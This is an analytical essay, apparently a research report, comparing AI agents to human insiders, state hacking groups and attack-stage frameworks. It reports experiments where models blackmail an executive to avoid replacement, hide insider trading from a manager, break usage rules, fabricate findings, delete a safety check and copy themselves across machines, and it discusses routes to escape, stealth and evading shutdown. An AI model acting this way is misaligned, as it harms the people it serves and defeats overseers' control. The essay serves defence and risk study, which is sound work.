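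People can also perform for their examiners. Graves recalls that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. She thinks models are easier to examine in one respect, because researchers can study their training data, probe their weights and copy them for further questioning. The translation method is an incomplete start, and its translations could be wrong.

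Testers could also make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from records of its real work. If the agent could not tell the tests from real work, good behaviour in them would be better evidence of how it behaves on the job. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's outputs, as colleagues might. This should help with shared faults, though models from different vendors may have learned some of the same habits from similar training text.

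Continuous vetting carries over to AI better than the initial background check. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders became active only after joining their organisation. An AI agent can also change after a company approves it. The developer may update the model, staff may rewrite its instructions piece by piece, or hostile text may get into its memory. Graves proposes rechecking models after changes in their training and when laboratories discover new ways for them to fail. She compares this to the periodic reinvestigation of cleared officials, which DCSA retired the month her article appeared. Continuous vetting, the newer system, is a better precedent for an agent because its instructions can change between tasks.

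### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Vetters look for circumstances that might give someone a reason to betray an employer. Intelligence officers often summarise those reasons as money, ideology, coercion and ego. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney (2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list has critics even when it is applied to people. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett argues that spy recruiters should use what researchers have learned about motivation since the early 1980s.

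Of the motives for insider betrayal, ideology has the closest counterpart in experiments with AI. In a scenario set at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, GPT-4.1 often blackmailed an executive when it had an assigned goal to defend, but never when it faced only the threat of replacement. The company could have rewritten that goal, though, which an employer cannot do with a committed communist's beliefs.

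Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model working as a trader received an insider tip and traded on it, although it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The model broke the rules to make money because that was its assigned goal, whereas a person who sells secrets for money usually wants to spend it.

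Coercion and ego have no clear counterparts in AI agents. A foreign intelligence service might coerce an official by threatening to reveal an affair, but someone who wants to control an AI agent can often do so by sending it hostile instructions, as the AgentWorm trials showed. Martin and Mercer say that flattery can improve a model's performance, but this does not show that wounded pride would lead a model to leak documents.

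### The critical path

A list of motives doesn't explain why one official in debt becomes a spy while thousands of others don't. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers describe a sequence they found in many cases. A person with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules, comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation then responds badly or does nothing. The risk grows as these factors accumulate. Very few employees go through the whole sequence, and a good response can still stop someone partway through.

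| Element of the path | Example in a person | Closest counterpart in AI experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Alcohol abuse, earlier rule-breaking | Habits from training, which may explain why models behaved so differently in the same scenario |
| Stressor | Bereavement, debt, a poor performance review | Threatened replacement, a conflict with an assigned goal |
| Concerning behaviour | Arguments, absences, security violations | Smaller breaches of permission that appear in logs |
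| Poor response by the organisation | Ignoring warning signs, an abrupt dismissal | Overruling an agent's objection while leaving its access unchanged |

Stressors are the part of insider motive profiles that best fits AI models. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 92 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. In Anthropic's experiment, no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict.

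The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because many loyal employees have bad experiences at work too. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and half of them had a negative experience at work last year. Investigating that half would mean investigating 5,000 people to find one spy, who might not be among them. Shaw and Sellers recognise that only a small minority of people with troubling characteristics go on to harm their employer.

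Experiments on models can provide stronger evidence about causes. Anthropic could rerun its scenario without the threat, the goal conflict or both and compare the results, but nobody can rerun Ames's career without his money troubles to see whether he would still have become a spy. The critical path may therefore be easier to test on AI models than on the people for whom Shaw and Sellers developed it, at least where its elements have counterparts in models.

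The main difference is time. A person usually takes months or years to follow the path, which gives colleagues a chance to notice. In the study of insiders who attacked computer systems, 80 per cent had already come to their organisation's attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or security violations. The Summit Bridge agent could learn about its replacement and send a threat on the same day, so a manager might see no warning signs before the blackmail message. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory can't build up a grievance from one task to the next, but a single folder of emails can contain every stressor needed.

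The way an organisation removes an insider matters for both people and models. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage incidents in one study of critical infrastructure systems. They also describe a dismissed chief information officer who hacked his former company several years later and blamed humiliating treatment by security staff. A model that nobody runs any more can't retaliate later, so politeness matters less. But an employer should withdraw an agent's access before putting news of its replacement where the agent can read it, which Summit Bridge failed to do.

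### Giving the agent an alternative

If a good response can take a person off the critical path, it might do the same for an AI agent. Gomez (2025) tested this in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, which drew on the critical path and used Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Blackmail fell sharply when models had a trusted channel for escalating a problem and a promise that the company would pause the decision while somebody independent reviewed it.

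One explanation follows from Becker's condition. The channel gave the model a legitimate way to pursue what it wanted, which raised *A*, the value of the honest alternative. It didn't make punishment more likely or more severe. Becker likewise notes that people have less incentive to commit crimes when legal work pays better. A channel like this could influence a model that is indifferent to punishment, provided the model has some goal the channel might serve.

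Another explanation is that the models were imitating people. They learned from text in which employees take disputes to a review board or a compliance officer, so the channel may have prompted them to act like those employees. Martin and Mercer point out that several techniques for improving models' answers, such as telling a model to take a breath first, also draw on human quirks. If imitation explains the result, the channel might work less well in situations with no familiar office counterpart.

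The result may also be partly due to the scenario, which gave the models few acceptable ways to object until Gomez added one. A formal channel might make less difference in a real office.

Even so, this is better evidence than an analogy alone, because Gomez tested whether a measure from human insider programmes reduced harmful behaviour in AI models. The channel is easy to set up, though someone has to read the messages and have the authority to pause a decision. If agents learned that nobody answered, or that reporting a problem led to immediate shutdown, they might stop using the channel.

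An agent also has to recognise that it has something to report. In METR's test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have reported that its account was out of credit, but it apparently treated the rule about which model to use as another obstacle to finishing the task.

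## Is a goal-directed AI like a state hacking group?

An AI that pursued a goal for months might resemble a state hacking group, or advanced persistent threat (APT), more than a worm or a disloyal employee. Such a group's goal can outlast all of its members, because a government set the goal and keeps paying for the work. Insider programmes, by contrast, try to explain why one person harms an employer.

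### What makes a threat persistent

An ordinary criminal gang usually looks for whoever is easiest to rob. If one company has good security, the gang tries another, since the money is worth the same. A spy agency that wants a particular ministry's mail can't switch victims, so it has to keep trying. It also has to stay hidden, because the ministry will shut out any intruder it discovers.

The NIST definition of an APT covers persistence, adaptation and typical objectives, which include stealing information, obstructing an organisation's work and getting into position to do either later. It doesn't mention a government, but in practice APTs usually have a state sponsor because few others will pay for years of work that brings in no income. An AI that could earn or steal its own computing might meet the definition without a sponsor.

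### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, software that organisations use to manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). GAO's earlier summary, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response*, dates the breach to September 2019 and says the SVR began with a "dry run" using test code. In February 2020 the SVR added hidden code that opened a way into customers' networks, and SolarWinds then unknowingly distributed the code in its software updates.

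The hidden code did nothing for about two weeks after a customer installed it. Then it collected information about the customer's systems and sent it to the SVR, which decided whether to go further, whereas a worm would have attacked every machine it could reach. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the SVR broke into fewer than 100. Several US federal agencies were among them.

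A security firm discovered the campaign in November 2020, up to 22 months after it began. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the SVR stayed hidden by using stolen or forged credentials and often sending its traffic through servers in the victim's own country. CISA had also seen attackers target the email accounts of incident response staff, so it advised victims to plan their response through channels outside the compromised network.

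### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, reports signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The group's targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and the US agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They feared it would do so in a crisis or war with the United States.

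Volt Typhoon keeps its access by using valid accounts and functions already built into the victim's systems, rather than relying on malware, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours. Once inside, it did little except learn about the network and renew its access. It probably copied one victim's database of staff credentials from three servers over four years. It also sent its traffic through hijacked home and office routers, which shows that an APT can use a botnet as a tool.

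### What an AI with a lasting goal would share

An AI with a lasting goal would have reasons to behave much like a state hacking group. It would choose methods to suit the target, return after a failure and hide to keep its access. The worm model leaves out these behaviors.

Defenders who use the APT model also expect an intruder to have several ways in. In December 2020, for example, a group of companies took control of the internet address that the SVR's hidden code first contacted. This would have disabled the code on networks where the SVR had gone no further. But CISA warned that the intrusion would probably continue wherever the SVR had already set up another channel. Defenders who found an AI agent on their network would similarly have to look for every account it might be using and every copy of it.

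CISA's advice about separate channels also applies to an AI. In Anthropic's Summit Bridge experiment, the agent learned from company email that an executive planned to shut it down. A security team that discussed an AI intruder by email could warn it in the same way.

A hacking group keeps its goal when members leave because others in the organisation behind it still know what the work is for. An AI's goal would have to be stored in its weights, through training, or in notes and instructions that the harness carries from one task to the next. Deleting the notes would remove the goal if it were stored only there, but not if it were in the weights, which every new copy of the model would share.

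### A hacking campaign that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Claude mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

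People chose the targets. They also decided when Claude could move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether it could use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it measured this. In its two examples, people account for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so the estimate may include human work elsewhere, such as setting up each campaign. The percentage is also a poor measure of control, because a two-minute approval can decide whether an attack happens.

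Claude apparently did not share the group's goal. The operators told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and their harness divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The threat actor was therefore still the people in GTG-1002, a state hacking group with an unusually capable tool.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

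Some outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical evidence that other defenders could check, such as the internet addresses the group used. Anthropic also names no victims and gives no reasons for blaming China. It has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works, although reporting Claude's mistakes does not serve that interest. The evidence is probably strongest on what Claude did, since Anthropic could see those requests directly, and weakest on who was behind the campaign.

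### How to recognise a lasting goal

An agent that breaks into a network may be following an order, making a mistake or pursuing a goal that will outlast the task. Four kinds of behaviour would help an investigator recognise a lasting goal.

| Behaviour | In a state hacking group | Closest example from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds another method after a failure | The SVR had ways into networks that didn't depend on Orion | The Toronto worm's agent removed a faulty check that was stopping its copies |
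| Passes up easy victims | The SVR entered fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 networks | No clear example; the Toronto worm spread wherever it could |
| Returns after a long gap | Volt Typhoon went back to the same organisations for years | Claude resumed GTG-1002's campaigns over several days, under human direction |
| Hides even when this slows it down | Volt Typhoon may have kept to office hours | Some agents hide the rules they broke to finish a task |

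Passing up easy victims is especially good evidence that an attacker is goal-directed. A program can find another method by trying everything it knows, but it needs some representation of its goal to ignore a machine it could easily break into. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Stuxnet also left most machines alone, so an investigator would still need to see how the program responds to an obstacle nobody planned for.

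None of the agents in the table showed all four behaviours, and all of them were working on tasks that people had set. METR's study of agents inside AI companies also found no real case of an agent taking extreme measures in pursuit of long-term power. For now, the APT model fits a hypothetical AI better than it fits the agents in these cases.

### When could an AI run a whole campaign?

In 2026 a group of AI policy researchers proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without people directing it. At a minimum, it would match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. It would need to carry out an attack from start to finish without being detected, and to keep itself running by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies, evading shutdown and improving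 its methods.

The researchers expect states to be the most likely early users of such agents. An agent would become a threat actor if its operators permanently lost control of it. This could happen if its goals diverged from theirs, an enemy took it over, or many agents interacted in unforeseen ways. The researchers think permanent loss of control is unlikely with the earliest agents, which would struggle to support themselves and resist shutdown.

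Their forecast assumes that such an agent could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert a month, or about 192 working hours. If agents can now complete tasks of *h* hours at that rate, and *h* doubles every *d* months, they will reach the target after

*d* · log₂(192 / *h*) months

METR measured an *h* of about 6.6 hours on software tasks for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 34 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured an *h* of 80 minutes in about mid-2025 and a doubling time of eight months. Reaching 192 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, or 57 months. The researchers therefore suggest that AI could reach 192 hours between 2028 and 2030, and call this a naive extrapolation.

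Progress has since looked faster. Air and colleagues cite a doubling time of about four months from METR, and the table shows how the dates would change at that rate. The last row uses the tasks that GPT-5.2 could complete 80 per cent of the time, which took people only 55 minutes.

| Starting point | At the original rate | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
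| Cyber tasks, 50% success | Spring 2030 | Late 2027 |
| Software tasks, 80% success | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

The cyber date in the last column assumes that cyber skills are improving at METR's estimated rate. Newer work by the Security Institute suggests that the starting point was also too low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can use more tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. Earlier tests allowed few tokens, so they underestimated what an attacker could achieve by using more. If the true *h* in mid-2025 was twice the measured value, the forecast date is one doubling time earlier.

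These trends may still be weak evidence about the abilities that distinguish an APT. Hiding from an active opponent for a year is different from finishing a long task with a clear answer, and an agent would need every important ability at once. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that little of the research on agents that carry out attacks covered the stages that need stealth or long-term awareness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents on security puzzles. They solved the easier ones quickly but consistently failed those that required long-term planning. They also rarely recovered from errors, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all. Better models may already have overcome some of these problems, but the puzzles don't test whether an agent can be patient.

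A long campaign leaves very little room for error. Suppose an intruder runs the same small risk each day of making a mistake that exposes it. To have an even chance of lasting 22 months, as the SVR may have done, it must keep that daily risk below about one in 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting five years, like Volt Typhoon, it must keep the risk below about one in 2,600.

GTG-1002 fell far short of this. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, and the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. An operator could make an agent work more slowly, and an operator running an open-weight model would have no provider watching. But it is uncertain whether today's agents would stay careful for a year with nobody correcting them.

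### No government to sanction

In April 2021 the United States formally blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds campaign and expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission, according to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). It also announced sanctions, which PBS's *U.S. expels Russian diplomats, imposes new round of sanctions* (2021) described as the first announced retaliation for the hack. The measures also responded to election interference. They targeted a government that had something to lose and could order its hackers to stop. An AI agent acting on its own has no payroll, headquarters or diplomats to target, and perhaps nobody could order it to stop.

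It would also be harder to establish who was responsible. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the servers it reuses. With an AI agent, the same clues might identify only the model. A state, a criminal gang and an agent that had escaped its operators could all leave similar traces if they used the same open-weight model. A government could also claim that its agent had acted without orders, and the victim might be unable to prove otherwise. An agent is easier to trace if its model is hosted by a provider, because the provider has records of the account.

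A government that sponsors hackers also has reasons to restrain them. If the US agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, China was saving its access to US infrastructure for a crisis, and using it earlier would have risked retaliation. An AI with no country to protect would lack that reason to wait, although it might still stay inactive to avoid discovery.

Hacking groups also have to choose their targets partly because they have limited staff. The SVR may not have had enough people to exploit 18,000 networks. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself at machine speed would be less limited, but each intrusion would still add to the risk of exposure. If each intrusion independently had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the campaign, 100 intrusions would carry about a 10 per cent risk of discovery, and 18,000 would make discovery almost certain. An AI trying to stay hidden would therefore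 still have to be selective, while one that only needed to act quickly could attack all 18,000 networks.

### Can a scale built on staff and budgets rank an AI?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues developed a five-level scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report on protecting models from theft. The scale ranks an operation partly by the people and money behind it.

| Level | Typical operation | People, up to | Budget, up to |
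|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an opportunity | 1 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading cyber power | 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The scale has become a common reference. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same five levels for attackers who want to steal research ideas instead of models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer that describes its protections using the security levels RAND based on the scale. The paper criticizes RAND's standard for level 2, that a system can "likely" stop attackers at that level, because it gives no probability.

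In human groups, staff and budget tend to rise together because skilled people need wages. In an AI operation, they need not. At $2 an hour for each copy's processor, running 1,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that completed Palisade's four-machine chain, would cost $336,000 for a week. If each copy counted as a person, the operation would have the staff of level 5 and the budget of level 3. If it ran on stolen processors, its budget would be lower than an amateur's.

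Counting copies as people is wrong, since 1,000 copies of a small model are not 1,000 experts. RAND's definitions partly avoid this problem because they also describe skill. Level 2, for example, is defined by comparison with one person who is broadly capable in information security and spends several weeks on the operation. An evaluator could therefore ignore the AI's staff and budget and ask which human team would achieve the same results. The researchers who proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" do this when they set their threshold at level 3.

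An AI's skills may be too uneven to rate at a single level. An agent could be as good as a crime syndicate at finding weaknesses but no better than an amateur at staying hidden. A hospital worried about ransomware would care most about how quickly the agent could break in, while a ministry worried about espionage would care more about how long it could go unnoticed. Both would learn more from a separate grade for each ability than from an average.

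Money would still matter, since a larger token budget makes success more likely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* grades money separately from infrastructure, because money determines what an attacker can acquire, while infrastructure is what the attacker already controls. Under such a scheme, an agent with no money and 1,000 stolen processors would rank at the bottom for money but much higher for infrastructure.

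## Do attack-stage frameworks fit an AI acting on its own?

RAND's scale ranks attackers largely by their resources. Security teams also study how attackers behave, by dividing an attack into stages and looking for places to interrupt it. The frameworks they use are based on attacks by people, and fit an AI agent fairly well when it breaks into a network from outside, but poorly when it already has access or when its only aim is to copy itself.

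### The kill chain

In the US military, a "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to checking whether an attack on it worked. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to state hacking groups. They worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruders choose a target and learn about it, for example by collecting staff email addresses.
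2. Weaponisation: they hide a malicious program in something harmless-looking, such as a PDF, together with code that exploits a software flaw.
3. Delivery: they get it to the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: their code runs, because of a flaw or because they have tricked a user.
5. Installation: the program sets up a lasting way into the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server for instructions, and a person takes over.
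7. Actions on objectives: the intruders do what they came for, typically stealing data.

Intruders must complete every stage to succeed, so Hutchins and colleagues concluded that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". This contradicted the common view that attackers have a built-in advantage over defenders.

Hutchins and colleagues' argument also depends on their claim that intruders have to reuse tools and servers to keep costs down, so defenders who study one attempt can recognise parts of the next. In their example, defenders block a delivery in December and find a previously unknown exploit in it. In March the intruders get past the earlier defences by changing the packaging and delivery route, but they use the same exploit, which the defenders now know about. By June the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

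An AI agent could weaken this argument by making it easier to change methods, as the Toronto worm did by composing attacks for each target. But the worm was more repetitive at other stages. Guan and colleagues report that it contacted infected machines in a recognisable way and systematically reused passwords, patterns that defenders could look for. They warn that a later worm could generate ways to hide these patterns.

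Hutchins and colleagues designed the chain for intrusions that people carry out by hand. They believed antivirus software had already greatly reduced the risk from self-spreading code. Applying the chain to a self-copying AI therefore extends it to a kind of threat they had largely set aside.

### A catalogue without a fixed order

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It calls these methods techniques and groups them by tactic, which is the intruder's aim at some point in an attack, such as gaining more privileges or moving to another machine. An intruder can pursue the tactics in any order, repeat them or skip some, so blocking one doesn't necessarily stop the attack.

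The 13 October 2026 version of MITRE's ATT&CK framework lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In April, MITRE split one tactic, defence evasion, into stealth and defence impairment. This distinction is useful for classifying what AI agents do. For example, the Toronto agents removed a safety check from their own code, which is closer to impairment, but they had no tools for hiding.

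### Adapting the stages to AI

RepliBench, a 2025 set of self-replication tests, measures whether an agent can obtain resources, get its model's weights out of the developer's systems, deploy a copy on other computers, and keep that copy running. Most of these steps are missing from the kill chain, which describes attacks where the intruder's tools are easy to copy and the operator is safely elsewhere.

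On most of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, since an agent with a 6.7 per cent chance on each independent try would reach it. If an agent only just met the standard in all four domains and had to complete one task from each, it would complete all four at the first try about once in 50,000 attempts, but would have a 6 per cent chance with ten tries at each. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models that Air and colleagues tested at Palisade improved greatly within a year.

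*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* (2026) covers more of what a misaligned agent might do. Its author has led security at a growing company and reports having no formal education in AI safety. The matrix borrows its structure from ATT&CK and treats the agent as an intelligent insider. Its six tactics are discovery, defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration (copying weights or data out), replication and persistence. They are ordered roughly from least to most serious, but an agent could pursue several at once.

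For each technique, the author gives possible defences and rates how fully agents have carried it out in published tests and incidents. Only four of the 25 techniques get the top rating, "full". All four ratings are based at least partly on the GTG-1002 spying campaign, in which people chose the targets. The matrix describes the campaign's data theft as happening "without human oversight", although Anthropic reported that people decided which data to take. The ratings are therefore evidence of what an agent can do for an attacker, and only indirectly of what it might do alone.

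Some ratings are also out of date. The matrix lists recursive replication, in which a copy makes further copies, as "theoretical", with success close to zero. Palisade's agents have since completed a chain of three takeovers. The author recognises the problem and recommends retesting after every major model release.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the kill chain in 2025 to ask which stages of an attack become cheaper with AI. A large saving at one stage can have little effect on the total cost if that stage is a small part of it. If writing an exploit accounts for 10 per cent of an attack's cost, an AI that does it for nothing saves the attacker only 10 per cent, but if it accounts for 60 per cent, an AI that does it at a tenth of the cost saves 54 per cent.

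Guan and colleagues criticise this and similar evaluations for using simple harnesses and isolated puzzles, which may underestimate what agents can do on a network. A cost comparison also suits AI as a tool better than AI as a threat actor. A criminal gang can compare an AI's price with a programmer's wages, but an agent acting alone has no programmer to replace. The relevant factors for the agent are the computing power it needs and the risk of discovery.

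### Multiplying the stages

The Palisade experiments show how failures at each stage add up. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B made 47 attempts to break into a first machine and copy itself there.

| Step | Runs that completed it | Share of runs that completed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 45 of 47 | 96% |
| Obtained a password | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in | 31 | 91% |
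| Gained administrator control | 30 | 97% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 80% |
| Copied the model | 9 | 75% |
| Started the copy | 9 | 100% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the nine percentages gives the overall success rate, about 19 per cent, because each step's count cancels the next step's denominator, leaving 9 ÷ 47. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, since each percentage covers only the runs that reached that step.

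The overall rate would have risen to 30 per cent if the agent had never failed at any of the four hacking steps, and to 38 per cent if it had instead always managed to start the second agent. That step exists only because the researchers divided the work between two agents so that neither would run out of working memory. A better harness might therefore remove the largest source of failure without any improvement in the model.

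Tests of a single stage can also mislead. Claude Opus 4 gained administrator control in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. It would have received a perfect score on a test of hacking alone, despite a success rate of 6 per cent over the whole path.

The multiplication supports Hutchins and colleagues' claim as long as the defence always works. A defence that always blocks one necessary step reduces the overall success rate to zero. A defence that blocks 90 per cent of attempts to copy the model would reduce the rate from 19 to 1.9 per cent, but an agent that made 100 independent attempts would still have an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

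### What retries do

At the Toronto worm's success rate of 44 per cent, three independent attempts would have an 82 per cent chance of breaking in (1 − 0.56³). The chance is lower if failures tend to cluster on the same machines. Suppose the worm succeeds 80 per cent of the time on half of the machines and 8 per cent of the time on the other half, which still averages 44 per cent. Three attempts would then break into 99 per cent of the easy machines and 22 per cent of the hard ones, or about 61 per cent overall.

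The machines in Toronto varied in much the same way. Guan and colleagues give separate success rates for them, with an unweighted average of 48 per cent. At those separate rates, three attempts per machine would succeed on about 74 per cent of the machines, compared with 86 per cent if every machine had the average rate.

Attempts can also affect each other. Some of the worm's attacks failed because the targeted service had stopped working properly, probably after an earlier attempt. Others became easier because a copy elsewhere had found a password and shared it. A formula that treats attempts as independent leaves out both effects.

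The agent's chance of success also depends on whether a failure sends it back to the beginning. At the Palisade rates, three independent attempts at the whole path would give a 47 per cent chance of success. If the agent could keep its progress and make three attempts at each step, the chance would be 84 per cent. A long chain of stages is therefore weak protection against an agent that can pause, save what it has found and retry a failed step.

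### Where the stages don't fit

An agent that works inside a company can skip much of the kill chain. It already has an account, so it needs no malicious attachment or hidden way in, and it needs to exploit a flaw only to gain more access. The agent that blackmailed an executive in the Summit Bridge experiment read the email it was supposed to read and then sent a message. Most of the defences that Hutchins and colleagues describe would have had nothing to act on. In the Palisade runs, an agent that started with administrator control would have needed only the last five steps, which 9 of 30 runs completed.

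The command and control stage may also be missing, since a copy that runs its own model needs no orders. If a copy uses a model on another machine, as most would in the Toronto design, defenders can still look for and cut the connection between them, although it carries the model's decisions rather than a person's orders.

Agents also take steps in an unexpected order or leave some out. In Palisade's second round, agents logged in to the target machine in 90 of 114 runs but gained administrator control in 107. Some agents didn't need to log in because a flaw on the machine let them run commands directly. A defence against stolen passwords would not have stopped those agents.

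Other steps are not on the list. Because of a set-up mistake, one machine in Toronto did not trust the laboratory's security certificate, so the worm could not download software there. The agent worked out what was wrong and used an unencrypted connection instead, although its instructions contained nothing about certificates. An analyst could perhaps find a heading for this step in ATT&CK, but probably would not have predicted it from the catalogue.

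The orderly stages in these experiments are partly the researchers' work. The small model in the Toronto worm tended to seek administrator control before it had any access to the machine. Guan and colleagues therefore divided its work into eight phases and added checks to stop it moving on too early. They also cite Incalmo, an AI hacking system that succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks after its developers redesigned it around the kill chain. The frameworks are evidently a good way to organise an agent, but agents whose harness makes them follow a human plan are weak evidence that AI attacks naturally take this form. A more capable model might need less structure and behave less predictably.

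ATT&CK is also limited because MITRE (2026) bases it on "real-world observations". This keeps out speculation, but it also means that nearly all the behaviour in the catalogue comes from human attackers, and that a method only an AI would use will be missing until somebody has seen it. MITRE does add new methods as they appear, and the October 2026 version includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI.

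The loss-of-control matrix includes four techniques intended to fill this gap, all proposed without evidence that agents have used them. One is keeping dormant backup copies that start only when the main ones go down. Another is organising copies into separate cells so that finding one cell doesn't expose the others. These techniques give defenders useful possibilities to consider, but the cell structure comes from human clandestine organisations, so even this speculation relies on human precedent.

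### Before the first stage, and after the last

The kill chain begins when intruders choose a target. By then they already have a goal, and defenders usually can't influence the goals of a foreign government. But an AI agent may develop a harmful goal or habit during training, long before it has a target, and the developer, who controls the training, can influence this.

None of these frameworks has a stage for how an agent becomes misaligned. The matrix starts with an agent that is already misaligned and treats the cause as "out of scope". That is a reasonable limit for a guide to network defence, but it leaves out the point at which a developer might prevent the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues argue for moving defences to earlier stages, and their reasoning applies just as well to training. For example, the training that Kutasov and colleagues used to reduce blackmail changed nothing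 about the network or the agent's access.

An analyst could add at least two stages to the chain before reconnaissance. In one, the agent acquires a harmful goal or habit, and in the other, somebody gives the agent the access it needs to act on that goal or habit. These stages could happen in either order, because an agent that already has access might acquire its goal from a hostile text or a conflict in its instructions.

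The end of the chain needs changing too. Hutchins and colleagues treat spreading to another machine as a step toward a further objective, such as stealing data, so defenders who stop intruders just before the theft have prevented the main harm. For an agent whose aim is to keep running, a working copy on another machine is already a success. Defenders sometimes let human intruders continue in order to study them, but letting such an agent get as far as copying itself might allow the outcome they need to prevent. RepliBench and the matrix handle this better because they treat copying and gathering resources as worth testing in their own right.

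### What a stage-by-stage test can show

Testing stages separately can give early warning. GPT-5 obtained a password in 46 of its 47 Palisade runs but never produced a working copy, so its difficulty lay in the later steps. An evaluator who recorded only the final result would have missed how much of the attack it could already complete. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

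Testing stages separately can also put an upper limit on how often an agent completes the whole path, because it can't do so more often than it completes any necessary stage under the same conditions. But it is hard to know which stages are necessary. Failing an identity check would stop an agent that had to rent a server in its own name, but not one that could use a stolen account.

Separate stage scores leave a wide range of possible success rates below the ceiling. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time in each of four stages, tested separately. If the results are independent, it will complete the whole path about 6 per cent of the time. If the same circumstances make all four stages easy or hard, the rate could be as high as 50 per cent. If an approach that helps at one stage always causes failure at another, the rate could be zero. Only tests that run the stages together can distinguish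 these cases.

Readers can also mistake the success rate for one stage for that of a whole attack. The 44 per cent figure from Toronto seems to cover only attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness, which it did 82 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 36 per cent. This is close to the 34 per cent calculated from the team's counts for each machine, which show that the worm gained administrator control in 337 of 996 attempts.

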